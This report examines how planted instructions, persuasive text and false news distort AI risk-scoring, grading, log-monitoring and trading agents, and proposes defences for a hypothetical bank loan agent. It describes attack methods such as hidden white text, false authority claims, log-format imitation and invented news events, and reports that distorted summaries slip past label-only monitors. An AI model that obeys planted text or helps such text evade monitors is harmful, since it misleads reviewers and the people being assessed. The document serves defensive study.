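| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks, so it did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three. If 10 of every 1,000 requests at the bank were attacks, Llama Guard 4 would catch about six of them and flag about 296 of the 990 legitimate requests, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. The two Llama models sort text into general categories of harmful content, so they probably classify a request to approve a loan as harmless unless they are also given the loan limit.

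### Instructions hidden in the text being scored

An applicant can't type to the agent but can put text in the file it reads. The best parallels come from research on language models used as judges, which grade or rank other people's work. This research is young. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) went through 863 works for their survey of the security risks, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and selected 45.

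An experiment with school essays closely resembles the applicant's attack. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade trial exams from Estonia against the official rubric. The model scored nine aspects separately, from 0 to 3 points each, and explained its reasoning before giving each mark. The researchers then took 100 randomly chosen essays by ninth-graders, added a sentence demanding the top mark to each one, and repeated the grading.

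Every essay scored higher with the added sentence. The average gain was 6.43 points out of 27, and individual gains ranged from 2 to 16. Without the sentence, GPT-4.1 had given the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of about 17.8 points, so the average could rise by at most 9.2. The actual gain was roughly 70% of that. A shift of 6.43 points out of 27 is equivalent to 24 points on the bank's scale, enough to lower a file's score from 72 to 48.

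Evidently, neither the detailed rubric nor making the model explain itself protected the marks. But Karjus and colleagues describe this as a small investigation, not a systematic analysis. They tested one model and one sentence, and their grading prompt had no protection against planted instructions.

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of model matters when AI reviews scientific papers. The researchers hid text in tiny white type on the last page of each paper, using 15 kinds that ranged from disguised instructions to invented endorsements. Thirteen models scored the papers on seven criteria, for up to 35 points, and a total above 20 meant some form of acceptance. Eight open models reviewed 200 papers, and five proprietary ones reviewed 50.

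On Mistral Small, the most effective text added an average of 13.95 points, and the reported increase in acceptances reached 86.3%. Gemma 3 did almost as badly. Among the proprietary models, the largest increase in acceptances was 13.0%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 2% (one paper in 50) on Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero on GPT-5. Some of the invented endorsements lowered scores. With GPT-5, a false claim of wide approval reduced a paper's score by almost a full point.

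Scores can shift without changing any decision. One kind of hidden text raised GPT-5 Mini's scores by 1.84 points on average, but the model accepted no more papers. The largest average shift on a proprietary model was 2.54 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. At the bank, lowering a score by 7 points would let a file that deserves 66 skip review, but not one that deserves 72. Planted text that shifts scores slightly is therefore most useful to applicants just above the cutoff, and it's harder to notice there because the resulting score is plausible.

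### False values in extracted records

Many risk agents extract facts from documents for a person or another program to use, rather than producing a score themselves. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested planted instructions on six industrial tasks of this kind, such as extracting the terms of a supplier's quote or classifying the hazards of a chemical from its safety sheet. Each instruction told the model to override its task, leave out information, falsify a value, break the required format or disclose something confidential.

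Of 3,000 trials, 1,953 succeeded (65.1%). That average depends heavily on three small open models, each of which failed more than 83% of the time:

| Model | All instructions | Falsifying a value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | not stated separately |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | not stated separately |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% | not stated separately |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% | 45% |

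(The paper lists the Claude model as Sonnet 4.6 in its description of the experiment and as Sonnet 5 in the results.)

Falsification was the most successful type of planted instruction in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance planning. Claude Sonnet followed 45% of the instructions asking for a false value but no more than 5% of any other type. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure looks like normal work, unlike a request to abandon the task. The experiment doesn't quite support their further conclusion that models are especially susceptible to misinformation, because the planted text still told the model to change a value, which makes it prompt injection with a false value as its goal.

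Instructions hidden in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and instructions added to the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time. The 57.0% figure is the relevant one for text planted by an applicant. The test documents were synthetic, and a program counted successes by searching the output for telltale text, without checking whether the rest of the record was correct.

In one procurement trial, Claude Sonnet ignored an instruction to change a supplier's price, kept the real total of $11,040 and recorded the attempt in a compliance field. A bank would want this behavior, as long as someone reviews that field. In another trial, the model warned about a suspicious passage but copied a confidential reference number into the warning.

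### Memos are easier to distort than labels

Security teams use risk-analysis agents to read logs, the records that servers keep of the requests they receive. An attacker can write part of a log entry by sending a request, because the entry stores details such as the web address requested and the username tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted instructions in such fields and asked GPT-4o mini to label each entry as benign or malicious, summarise it, and recommend what to do. They tested four kinds of instruction against four levels of defence. Each combination had 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded real kinds of attack.

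The table shows how often the planted text worked, averaged over the four kinds:

| Job | No defence | Output limited to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 21% | 12% |
| Summary | 38% | 16% |
| Recommendation | 21% | 8% |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of attack. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority got the undefended model to label 68% of malicious entries benign. Text that imitated the log's formatting distorted 96% of summaries without a defence, and 38% when the model had to choose from fixed wording. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels among those 96%. The summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, so a monitor that checks only labels would miss nearly all of these distortions.

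A misleading memo can undermine human review, the bank's main safeguard, even when the risk score is correct. The agent might correctly score a file at 72 and send it to a reviewer with a memo that omits three late payments. The reviewer would then make the final decision from a distorted account. Checking the score alone wouldn't reveal the omission, and moving the calculation into a separate scoring service wouldn't fix the memo.

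Pandey and Bhujang used one small model and no real traffic, so their percentages won't carry over to other systems. They also found that older literature can be a poor guide for planning tests. Their simulator, based on earlier findings, predicted that plain override commands would work 92% of the time on the undefended labels, but the actual rate was zero.

### Persuasion without a command

Text that contains no instructions can still affect the score a model gives. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added flattery, pleas for sympathy, claims that an expert had approved the answer and other persuasive remarks to wrong solutions to maths problems. The maths stayed the same, so a fair judge should have given the same score. Fourteen models graded the solutions from 0 to 5.

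The effects were small. In the published comparison of four models, the largest average increase from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The most effective technique on average was to suggest that the judge had approved similar work before. The effects on GPT-4o ranged from a 6.5% decrease to a 4.2% increase, and appeals to majority opinion lowered its scores on all six sets of problems. Combining two techniques raised one model's scores by up to 10.6%.

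Hwang and colleagues say that all the models are vulnerable, but they count any increase as a success, however slight, and some of those increases could be noise. Their finding that larger models weren't reliably safer is more solid. GPT-4o, for example, was affected more often than GPT-4o mini. Telling one model to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible, because it incorporated the persuasive remarks into its reasoning.

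Maths problems have right answers that a model can check, but whether a business plan is convincing is much more a matter of judgement. Persuasion could therefore have more effect on assessments of business plans, though this experiment doesn't measure how much. Applicants also have every right to praise their own plans, and a filter that removed persuasive language would delete most of their cover letters.

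### False news against commands

Wang and Saxena compared information injection with prompt injection on a trading agent built on GPT-4o mini. The agent receives a stock's prices, technical indicators and news, then chooses to buy, sell or hold and gives a number of shares. They recorded its normal decision for 15 American stocks, added one fabricated text to the news and asked again. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. Neither changed in 150 reruns without a fabricated text, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

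| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about market mood | 50.7% |
| All false information (3,750 runs) | 61.7% |
| Commands and similar attacks (3,000 runs) | 13.8% |

The last figure includes attempts to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Without those attempts, the rate is 16.2%, still about a quarter of the rate for false information. Two short reports of serious wrongdoing by executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. In a separate test with 22 kinds of invented event, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted.

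A trading agent should react when a company's chief executive is arrested, so a high rate isn't entirely a sign of weakness. The 62% partly measures how heavily this agent relies on news. An agent that ignored the news would score zero, but it would also miss every real arrest.

The experiment also doesn't show that false evidence always works better than commands. Watson and colleagues' commands succeeded far more often, though on different models doing different work. The trading agent had a strict policy and only three possible actions, which limited how much a command could change its behavior. Commands can influence a loan agent in more ways if it reads long documents and writes a memo.

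### Why an obedient agent can still be wrong

An agent deceived by false news has followed its instructions, so what matters is how far it should believe what it reads. Take again the news item about an applicant's large new contract. Say that 10% of similar applicants have just won a large contract. If an applicant has won one, there is a 50% chance that a report appears. If not, a mistaken report appears only 0.5% of the time. The probability that the contract is real is then

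$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.005} \approx 92\%$$

Now suppose applicants have learned that the bank reads the news, and 30% of those without a contract plant a report. With 0.30 in place of 0.005, the same formula gives about 16%. (All these numbers are invented.) The two cases differ in how easily an interested party could have placed the news item. Its wording could be identical in both, so the agent can't detect the difference by reading the item more carefully.

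Wang and Saxena also argue that a filter that sees only the text can't block more false reports without also blocking true ones that look like them. In one of their tests, a false report worked in every run, but it never worked once they removed either its named source or its signs of urgency, even though the claim stayed the same. Real news has those features too, so a filter can't simply reject every report that has them. The test covered one stock with five runs per version, so it shows that presentation can matter but not how often it does.

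False evidence was much less effective when the agent had something to check it against. Fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy and its real indicators already supported the purchase. The two groups contained different stocks, so other differences may have contributed. For the bank, this suggests that a false claim about past payments is less dangerous than one about a future contract, which nothing in the file contradicts.

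Giving the agent more news doesn't help if none of it bears on the false claim. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the false one, and the attack still succeeded every time on the three stocks they tried. The extra headlines were about the wider market and none contradicted the false report, so it is still unknown how the agent would have weighed a denial from the company.

### What larger models and extra agents changed

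Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two more capable models, using five stocks and three runs of each:

| Model | False event | Market mood | Fake indicators | Several sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

(The average counts false events twice, because two of the five attacks were of that type.)

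They attribute the result in the middle row to consistency checking. GPT-4o could compare fake indicators with the real ones in its input and detect the conflict, but an invented arrest contradicted nothing in that input, and a larger model has no more access to the outside world than a small one.

This explanation fits GPT-5 less well. Fake indicators misled GPT-5 60% of the time, although it had the same real indicators for comparison. False events misled it much less often than they misled GPT-4o, and they had no effect on the two stocks it didn't plan to trade. Greater capability therefore helped against the most dangerous kind of false evidence, but not reliably. The test covered only five stocks, so a few different decisions would change these percentages a lot.

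The
 presentation of the false text also mattered. In most experiments, the researchers put it in a block openly marked as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision in that format. When the same content appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the news, the model changed 46% of its decisions, and the other three models in that comparison changed 60% to 72% of theirs. Testing an agent only with clearly marked attacks can therefore miss its vulnerability to the same content when it is unmarked.

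Splitting the work among several agents reduced the effect of the false story in some arrangements. On eight stocks, a single agent changed its action in 75% of runs. The rate fell to 9% when three analysts reported to a fourth agent, which combined their views for the trader. It was 28% for a chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader. When three analysts debated before the trader decided, the rate was 74%, about the same as for a single agent, because the debate made the false story look like a consensus. The story survived in the intermediate reports in every arrangement, and the result depended on whether the trader received it as a hedged summary or as something everyone agreed on.

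Banks such as DBS already divide credit work among dozens of agents, which is encouraging, but the number of agents evidently doesn't protect the decision. The analysts in the trading test also shared one news feed. If all of a bank's agents read the same false article, their agreement adds no independent evidence.

### How well these results fit a loan agent

No study here matches the hypothetical bank's agent, and the closest one depends on the attack:

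| Attack at the bank | Closest study | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| An officer pressures the agent in chat | Yang and colleagues | The agents carry out transactions and don't return a score |
| An applicant's document asks for a low score | Karjus and colleagues | One older model, no tools and no records to check |
| A supplier's document asks for a false figure | Watson and colleagues | Synthetic documents and mostly small models |
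| A stranger plants text in a payment description | Pandey and Bhujang | One small model reading short log entries |
| A false news story describes the applicant | Wang and Saxena | The answer is buy, sell or hold |

The essay experiment is the closest match to the central case of an applicant trying to lower a risk score. The person being judged wrote the text, and the model followed a detailed rubric to produce a number. However, it also provides the least evidence of the five studies. The paper-reviewer study covers far more models in a similar setting, and its results suggest that the essay experiment would show a much smaller effect on a strong proprietary model.

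Many of the tested models are out of date and poor guides to what a bank would deploy now, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and the small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. None of the studies included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer proprietary models mostly resisted planted commands far better than older or smaller ones, so the high averages in the older tests probably overstate the risk to a well-chosen current model. There is less reason to expect newer models to handle false evidence better. GPT-5 did no better overall than GPT-4o, and a more capable model still wouldn't have the missing information about who wrote a report.

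These studies did not test several things that matter to a bank. None gave an agent a complete loan file in which internal records contradicted the applicant's documents. None planted the same false claim in a cover letter and in an outside news story to see whether agents trust the news story more. The attackers mostly used fixed texts and didn't adjust them to a particular bank's defences, so a determined applicant or broker might succeed more often than the attackers in these studies did. No study tested how many of the distorted memos credit officers would catch.

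## Limiting how far text can move a score

The hypothetical bank's agent has to read what the applicant wrote, and no filter will catch every false claim in it. But the bank can decide in advance how much any text may change the score. It has already moved the weights and the cutoff into a scoring service to keep them secret, and the same service can protect the score. The design has five steps:

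1. Code computes a score from verified records, such as the bank's own payment history and a credit bureau's report.
2. The model reads the documents and fills in fixed fields. Each entry points to the passage it came from.
3. Code compares the entries with independent records. Where the two disagree, it uses the record.
4. For anything that no record can settle, the model proposes a change to the score. Code cuts that change to at most 5 points in either direction.
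5. A person decides every file that scores above 60, every file whose documents conflict with the records, and every file for which the model proposed a change of more than 5 points.

Leaving the arithmetic to code also prevents ordinary mistakes. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, received a borrower's debt-to-income ratio, the number of missed payments, and explicit rules for low, medium and high risk. The correct answer was medium, which a few lines of code would return every time. With one wording of the question, some of the model's responses began with the wrong class and corrected it further down, so software that read only the first word would have recorded the wrong class.

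### Turning documents into fields

Instructions planted in a document can reach the next step through a free-text summary but not through a number. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents that rely on this difference in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In each, one model reads the untrusted text but can't act. It passes only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which acts without seeing the text. The shopping agent, for example, reduces each product review to two ratings from 0 to 10 and uses the median across reviews, which a single planted review usually can't move far.

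| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7%, 0% | 21.8%, 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0%, 0% | 90.0%, 91.0% |
| Software bug fixing | 98.9%, 0% | 68.3%, 45.0% |

The bug-fixing agent solved far fewer problems because bug reports contain details that don't fit into fixed fields. Loan files are probably in between, because debts and dates fit easily into fixed fields but the weaknesses of a business plan don't.

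The zeros show that planted commands no longer reached the model that acts. They don't show that the fields were correct. Planted text can still lead the first model to return a wrong number, and Jacob and colleagues say plainly that their method doesn't prevent deception. That is why the bank checks each value, as in this invented file:

| Field | Applicant's documents | Independent record | What the code does |
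|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €1.2 million (accounts, page 4) | €1.15 million paid into the firm's account | Uses €1.15 million |
| Late payments in two years | None (cover letter, paragraph 2) | Three in the payment history | Uses three and alerts a person |
| Loans from other lenders | None (application form) | One of €150,000 at the credit bureau | Uses the bureau's figure and alerts a person |
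| New contract | €400,000 a year (business plan, page 7) | None | Treats the claim as text, under the 5-point limit |

Before it compares values, the code checks that the cited passage exists and contains the value. This catches invented citations but not real passages that the model has misinterpreted. Torres and colleagues report that, in tests on synthetic money-laundering alerts, the score was 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.88 for whether the evidence supported the claim.

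### What a five-point limit does

Let $c$ be the score that the code computes from verified records and $t$ the change that the model proposes after reading the text. The final score is

$$s = c + \max(-5, \min(5, t))$$

Suppose text can lower a score by at most five points, and only files above 60 go to a person for review. A file that the records put at 68 can fall only to 63, so it is still reviewed, but one at 65 can fall to 60 and pass. Suppose also that 200 of every 1,000 files at the bank score above 60, and that 60 of those files score no higher than 65. (All these numbers are illustrative.) The limit then reduces the number of files that planted text could in principle keep from review by this route from 200 to 60 in every 1,000.

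This holds only under three conditions. The limit has to cover all the text in a file together, because five documents with a limit of 5 points each could move the score by 25. Every run has to start from the code's score, or an officer could lower a file's score by 5 points with each rerun. The bank has to check any figure from the applicant's accounts against an outside source before using it in $c$, because otherwise the applicant can change $c$ by any amount.

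Planted text can also cancel a true warning. Suppose the records put a file at 58 and honest news about the firm would add 4 points, sending it to a person at 62. If planted text turns that increase into a 5-point reduction, the file passes at 53. The score is 9 points lower than it would have been, but the limit hasn't been broken, and this file isn't among the 6%.

The limit also restricts changes that honest text justifies. Suppose an applicant with a score of 50 has just lost its largest customer to bankruptcy, and the only evidence is a news article. A careful analyst might raise the score to 70, but the limit caps it at 55. The file still goes to a reviewer if the model detects the warning and proposes the 20-point increase. The bank can make detection more likely by having the model read each document in a separate run, so that a cover letter can't influence how it reads the news.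 If 8% of files trigger proposals this large, reviewers get up to 80 more files per 1,000.

The limit doesn't have to be 5 points. A limit of 10 would let the honest article affect the score more, but it would also expose files scoring up to 70 to manipulation. To choose a limit, the bank could use old loans with known outcomes to check how much the text improved the prediction of default. If the text hardly helped, a smaller limit would reduce accuracy very little.

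The bank can also close most of the remaining gap by having a person review every file that scores above 60 on the records alone, whatever the text says. This adds reviews of files that honest good news in the text would have exempted, at most 60 per 1,000 files in this example. The bank still has to rely on the model for files that score 60 or below on the records.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a similar rule on security alerts in a simulated company. Detection software gave each alert a risk from 0 to 1. Alerts at 0.9 or above went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it called them benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those detected would have reached analysts whatever the model answered. Gemini 4 hid none of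 the other 25 from analysts, and it cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it hid 4 of 23 such attacks.

In an earlier setup, where models could close any alert they judged benign, 31% to 44% of the detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. Canale attributes most of the improvement since then to better detection before the model. The restriction on closing alerts saved only four attacks from being closed in the first three periods.

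The simulated attackers could also rewrite their text after seeing the model's verdict. Within eight attempts, they got the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to close 56% of the alerts it had previously left open, or 30% with the restriction. The successful texts gave plausible work-related explanations and contained no commands. Some small models that Canale trained for the job output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, which made the confidence requirement useless. The bank should therefore tie its limit to the code's score and ignore the model's reported confidence.

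### Letting text only raise the risk

A stricter rule would let text raise a risk score but never lower it. A persuasive or dishonest cover letter could then not improve the applicant's score. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter with a similar rule. A language model reviews doubtful inputs and can escalate one from review to denial, but it can't return a denied input to the allowed state.

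The first drawback for lending is that true good news doesn't count unless a record confirms it. A firm that has won a large contract gets no benefit until the payments arrive, and by then it may no longer need the loan.

The second drawback is that an applicant's rival can exploit the rule. A false story about unpaid suppliers could raise the applicant's score from 57 to 62 and delay its loan, and the rival could repeat this at every application. The rival could plant the story in an article or in the description of a two-cent payment. False news often worked in Wang and Saxena's trading study.

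Human review may not correct a distorted score. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a piece of work that came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks missed the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 if it supposedly came from an AI. In the researchers' regression, the estimated increase in error was 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. If credit officers behave like these teachers, a score that overstates risk could survive review more easily than one that understates it.

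A better rule takes account of who gains from the text. If an applicant discloses a lawsuit, the bank can let that raise the score, because the applicant has little reason to invent it. If the applicant makes a favourable claim, the bank can wait to lower the score until a record confirms it. Text from outsiders might come from the applicant's friends or rivals, so it shouldn't change the score by itself in either direction. Instead, the bank can send the file to a person, who checks the source and asks the applicant to respond. A rival can still cause delay, but a false story can't raise the score before someone has checked it.

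### An agent that missed the bad press

All these rules depend on the agent finding the bad news. Unit21, which sells software for detecting fraud and money laundering, learned in early 2026 that its agent could miss such news. It had hired the security firm Doyensec to test its platform, including the AI agents that investigate people and companies. Perelman (2026), Unit21's product marketing lead, described the result on 30 April in *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI*.

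One of the agents' tasks is to search the web for adverse media, meaning bad press about the person or company under review. The software built the search query directly from the name field in the subject's record, but search engines treat some punctuation marks as commands, for instance to exclude a word from the results. Doyensec created a record for a well-known person and added one of these marks to the surname, which excluded the most relevant pages from the search. The agent's summary reported no bad press and described an unrelated person.

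The model handled the results it received correctly. It would have written a case report with a clean search result, and the 5-point limit wouldn't have helped, because there was no warning for the limit to act on. Unit21 fixed the flaw by removing characters with a special meaning to search engines before the software builds the query. Perelman doesn't say whether Unit21 repeated any earlier searches.

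Doyensec also tried extensively to plant instructions for the model but, according to Perelman, found no attack that worked from start to finish. It noted that a path for such instructions existed in principle. Perelman attributes the lack of a working attack to how Unit21 assembles data. Ordinary code runs the database queries, calculates totals and selects what the model sees. The model doesn't write queries or choose which outside services to call, so an instruction in a name field can trigger very little.

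That explanation is plausible, and it matches the bank's reasons for letting the scoring service fetch its own records. Perelman's further claim that the model treats clearly marked data as data is weaker, because models easily confuse data with instructions. It is also unclear whether Doyensec tried to slant the wording of a report without triggering any unauthorised action. Unit21 is the only source for the test and has an interest in making its own design look good. Doyensec offers audits of AI systems on its *Large Language Models* page but doesn't appear to have published its own account of this test.

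The attack that worked exploited a flaw in the code, so letting code assemble the data isn't enough. The bank's research run should clean names before searching and search for the company's registration number too. Most small firms have no press coverage, so finding none is normal, but the search should at least find the firm's website or its entry in the company register. If it finds neither, the software should record the check as failed instead of clean.

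### Checking where the evidence came from

A provenance check establishes who issued a document, how it reached the bank and whether anyone has changed it since. Tax returns that the bank fetches from the tax office with the applicant's consent deserve more weight than a copy the applicant uploads. The software can store this information with each item and use it in three ways:

- It counts a document as an independent record only if the bank received it from the issuer or can verify the issuer's signature.
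- It counts articles by their origin, so that three reports based on one press release are one source.
- It marks any document that arrived or changed after the first score, since someone who disliked that score may have replaced it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a detailed record for research agencies that score applications with AI. The system hashes the original file, makes a copy that contains only the visible text, and hashes that too. It reports suspicious content instead of silently deleting it. Protected hardware then signs a record that links both hashes to the model, the scoring guide and the result. An auditor can later check whether someone altered the application before scoring, for instance by removing a damaging page.

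Bicakci stresses that such a record doesn't prove the score is right. A genuine, unaltered business plan can still be full of false claims, and a signature shows only who made them.

To see how much depends on one doubtful document, the bank can score the file with and without it. Suppose the records put a file at 64:

| Text the model reads | Change it proposes | Score after the limit |
|---|---|---|
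| All five documents | −9 | 59 |
| All except the business plan | −8 | 59 |
| All except the cover letter | −1 | 63 |

The cover letter accounts for 8 of the 9 points, so a person should read it. The software has to compare the proposed changes rather than the final scores, because the limit can hide a difference. For example, the final score is 59 with or without the business plan.

A large change in the score after a document is removed doesn't prove manipulation, since the document can matter for good reasons. If the cover letter and the business plan contain the same false claim, removing just one may change nothing, so the software should also remove everything from the same author at once. Because the model's answers vary between runs, the software could score the full set and each of the five reduced sets three times. That takes 18 runs, which the bank could reserve for files near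 the cutoff.

Torres and colleagues use a similar check on money-laundering alerts. They remove or change one piece of evidence and test whether the recommendation and its reasons change to match. An agent fails if it still cites a payment that the software has removed. Their system scored 0.76 out of 1 on this measure, so its stated reasons did not always reflect what had driven its decisions.

### What the reviewer sees

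The bank shouldn't assume that sending a file to a person always makes the decision safer. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk investments, while AI models almost never did. However, those people weren't professionals, and the models faced pressure from eager investors rather than planted text.

Brauchler (2026), of the security consultancy NCC Group, argues in *AI Security in Financial Services* that human review alone is not a security control. Reviewers who handle many cases are unlikely to notice subtle manipulation, and some interfaces show them one action while the model carries out another. Brauchler recommends business rules that work independently of the model's recommendation, as the bank's scoring service does.

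There seems to be no published experiment in which credit officers review memos distorted by planted text. The nearest evidence on checking extracted fields comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and knew which were wrong. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, and only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for which emissions count.

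For the bank, this suggests that showing the source passage next to each field will help officers catch wrong numbers, but will help much less with questions such as whether an unsigned contract counts as future revenue. Participants also corrected fewer figures when they had to type the right value, so officers should be able to reject a field with one click. A bonus for participants' accuracy had no clear effect.

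Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Professionals may be less prone to it than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. But American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) warns that bank reviewers may stop paying attention when errors are rare.

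A well-written memo can make over-reliance worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI advice even when they shouldn't have relied on it. Explanations helped when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. People also relied less on bad advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's.

The type of explanation can also affect which errors people catch. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty reasoning, according to AFIA's summary, *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. The bank should therefore test its review screen with its own officers before relying on it.

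An officer who sees only the agent's memo can't notice what planted text has removed from it, so the records have to be on the screen too. The bank could arrange the review like this:

1. The officer sees the code's score, the main reasons for it and the verified records, and writes down a provisional decision.
2. The screen then shows the extracted fields next to their source passages, with any conflicts at the top.
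3. The memo comes last, along with a list of the documents and warnings that it doesn't mention.
4. If the memo changes the officer's mind, the officer notes which piece of evidence was responsible.

This takes longer than reading a memo and clicking a button. With 200 reviews per 1,000 files, lengthening each review from 5 minutes to 12 raises the total from about 17 hours to 40.

A bank short of reviewers might have a second model check the first one's work, but that check isn't independent if the second model sees the first one's conclusion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. The second model should therefore score the file before receiving the first one's result, and the software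 should send the file to a person if the two disagree.

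## Choosing defences against prompt injection

Limits on data, outbound channels and the risk score reduce the damage that planted text can do at the hypothetical bank. The bank can also make planted text less likely to work by choosing a model that resists it, marking documents as data and training the model to respect the marks, filtering documents before the model reads them, or restricting what a document can trigger. The hardest test for any of these defences is an adaptive attack, which the attacker has adjusted to that defence.

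### Choosing the model

The bank needs a model anyway, and switching to a more resistant one takes little engineering. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* (November 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. PromptArmor took office tasks from the GDPval benchmark and planted attacks in them, based on real ones its researchers had found. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks aimed to do harm such as stealing data, installing ransomware or changing a system without permission.

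| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

These are nine of the 22 models on the leaderboard. All the published percentages fit 210 runs per model, which would be 42 test cases with five runs each. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times and Gemini 4 Argon nine times, and a difference of four runs is no reason to prefer one. Both differ from Grok 4.5 by far more than chance would explain.

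PromptArmor sells AI risk assessments to companies, so alarming numbers help its business, and it advertises the benchmark's high success rates as a strength. It also wrote the attacks, and the models might rank differently against another set. None of the attacks aimed to produce a wrong risk score, so the 2.4% isn't an estimate of how often a loan applicant could fool Gemini 4 Carbon.

Versions of the same model can differ as much as models from different companies. Grok's rate fell from 91.4% to 33.3% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, and OpenAI's fell from 33.3% to 7.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A bank that lets its supplier update the model automatically can't assume the old result still holds.

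Human attackers got past every model in a large public test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. At the bank, the agent's memo would look entirely normal after such an attack.

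The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low next to PromptArmor's partly because they include all of the participants' failed attempts while experimenting. Still, participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while an applicant would have to guess.

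Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. The bank therefore gains little by keeping its choice of model secret, because an applicant can test attacks on any commercial model and submit one that works. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could have been due to chance. The 13 models tested are now old, but Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

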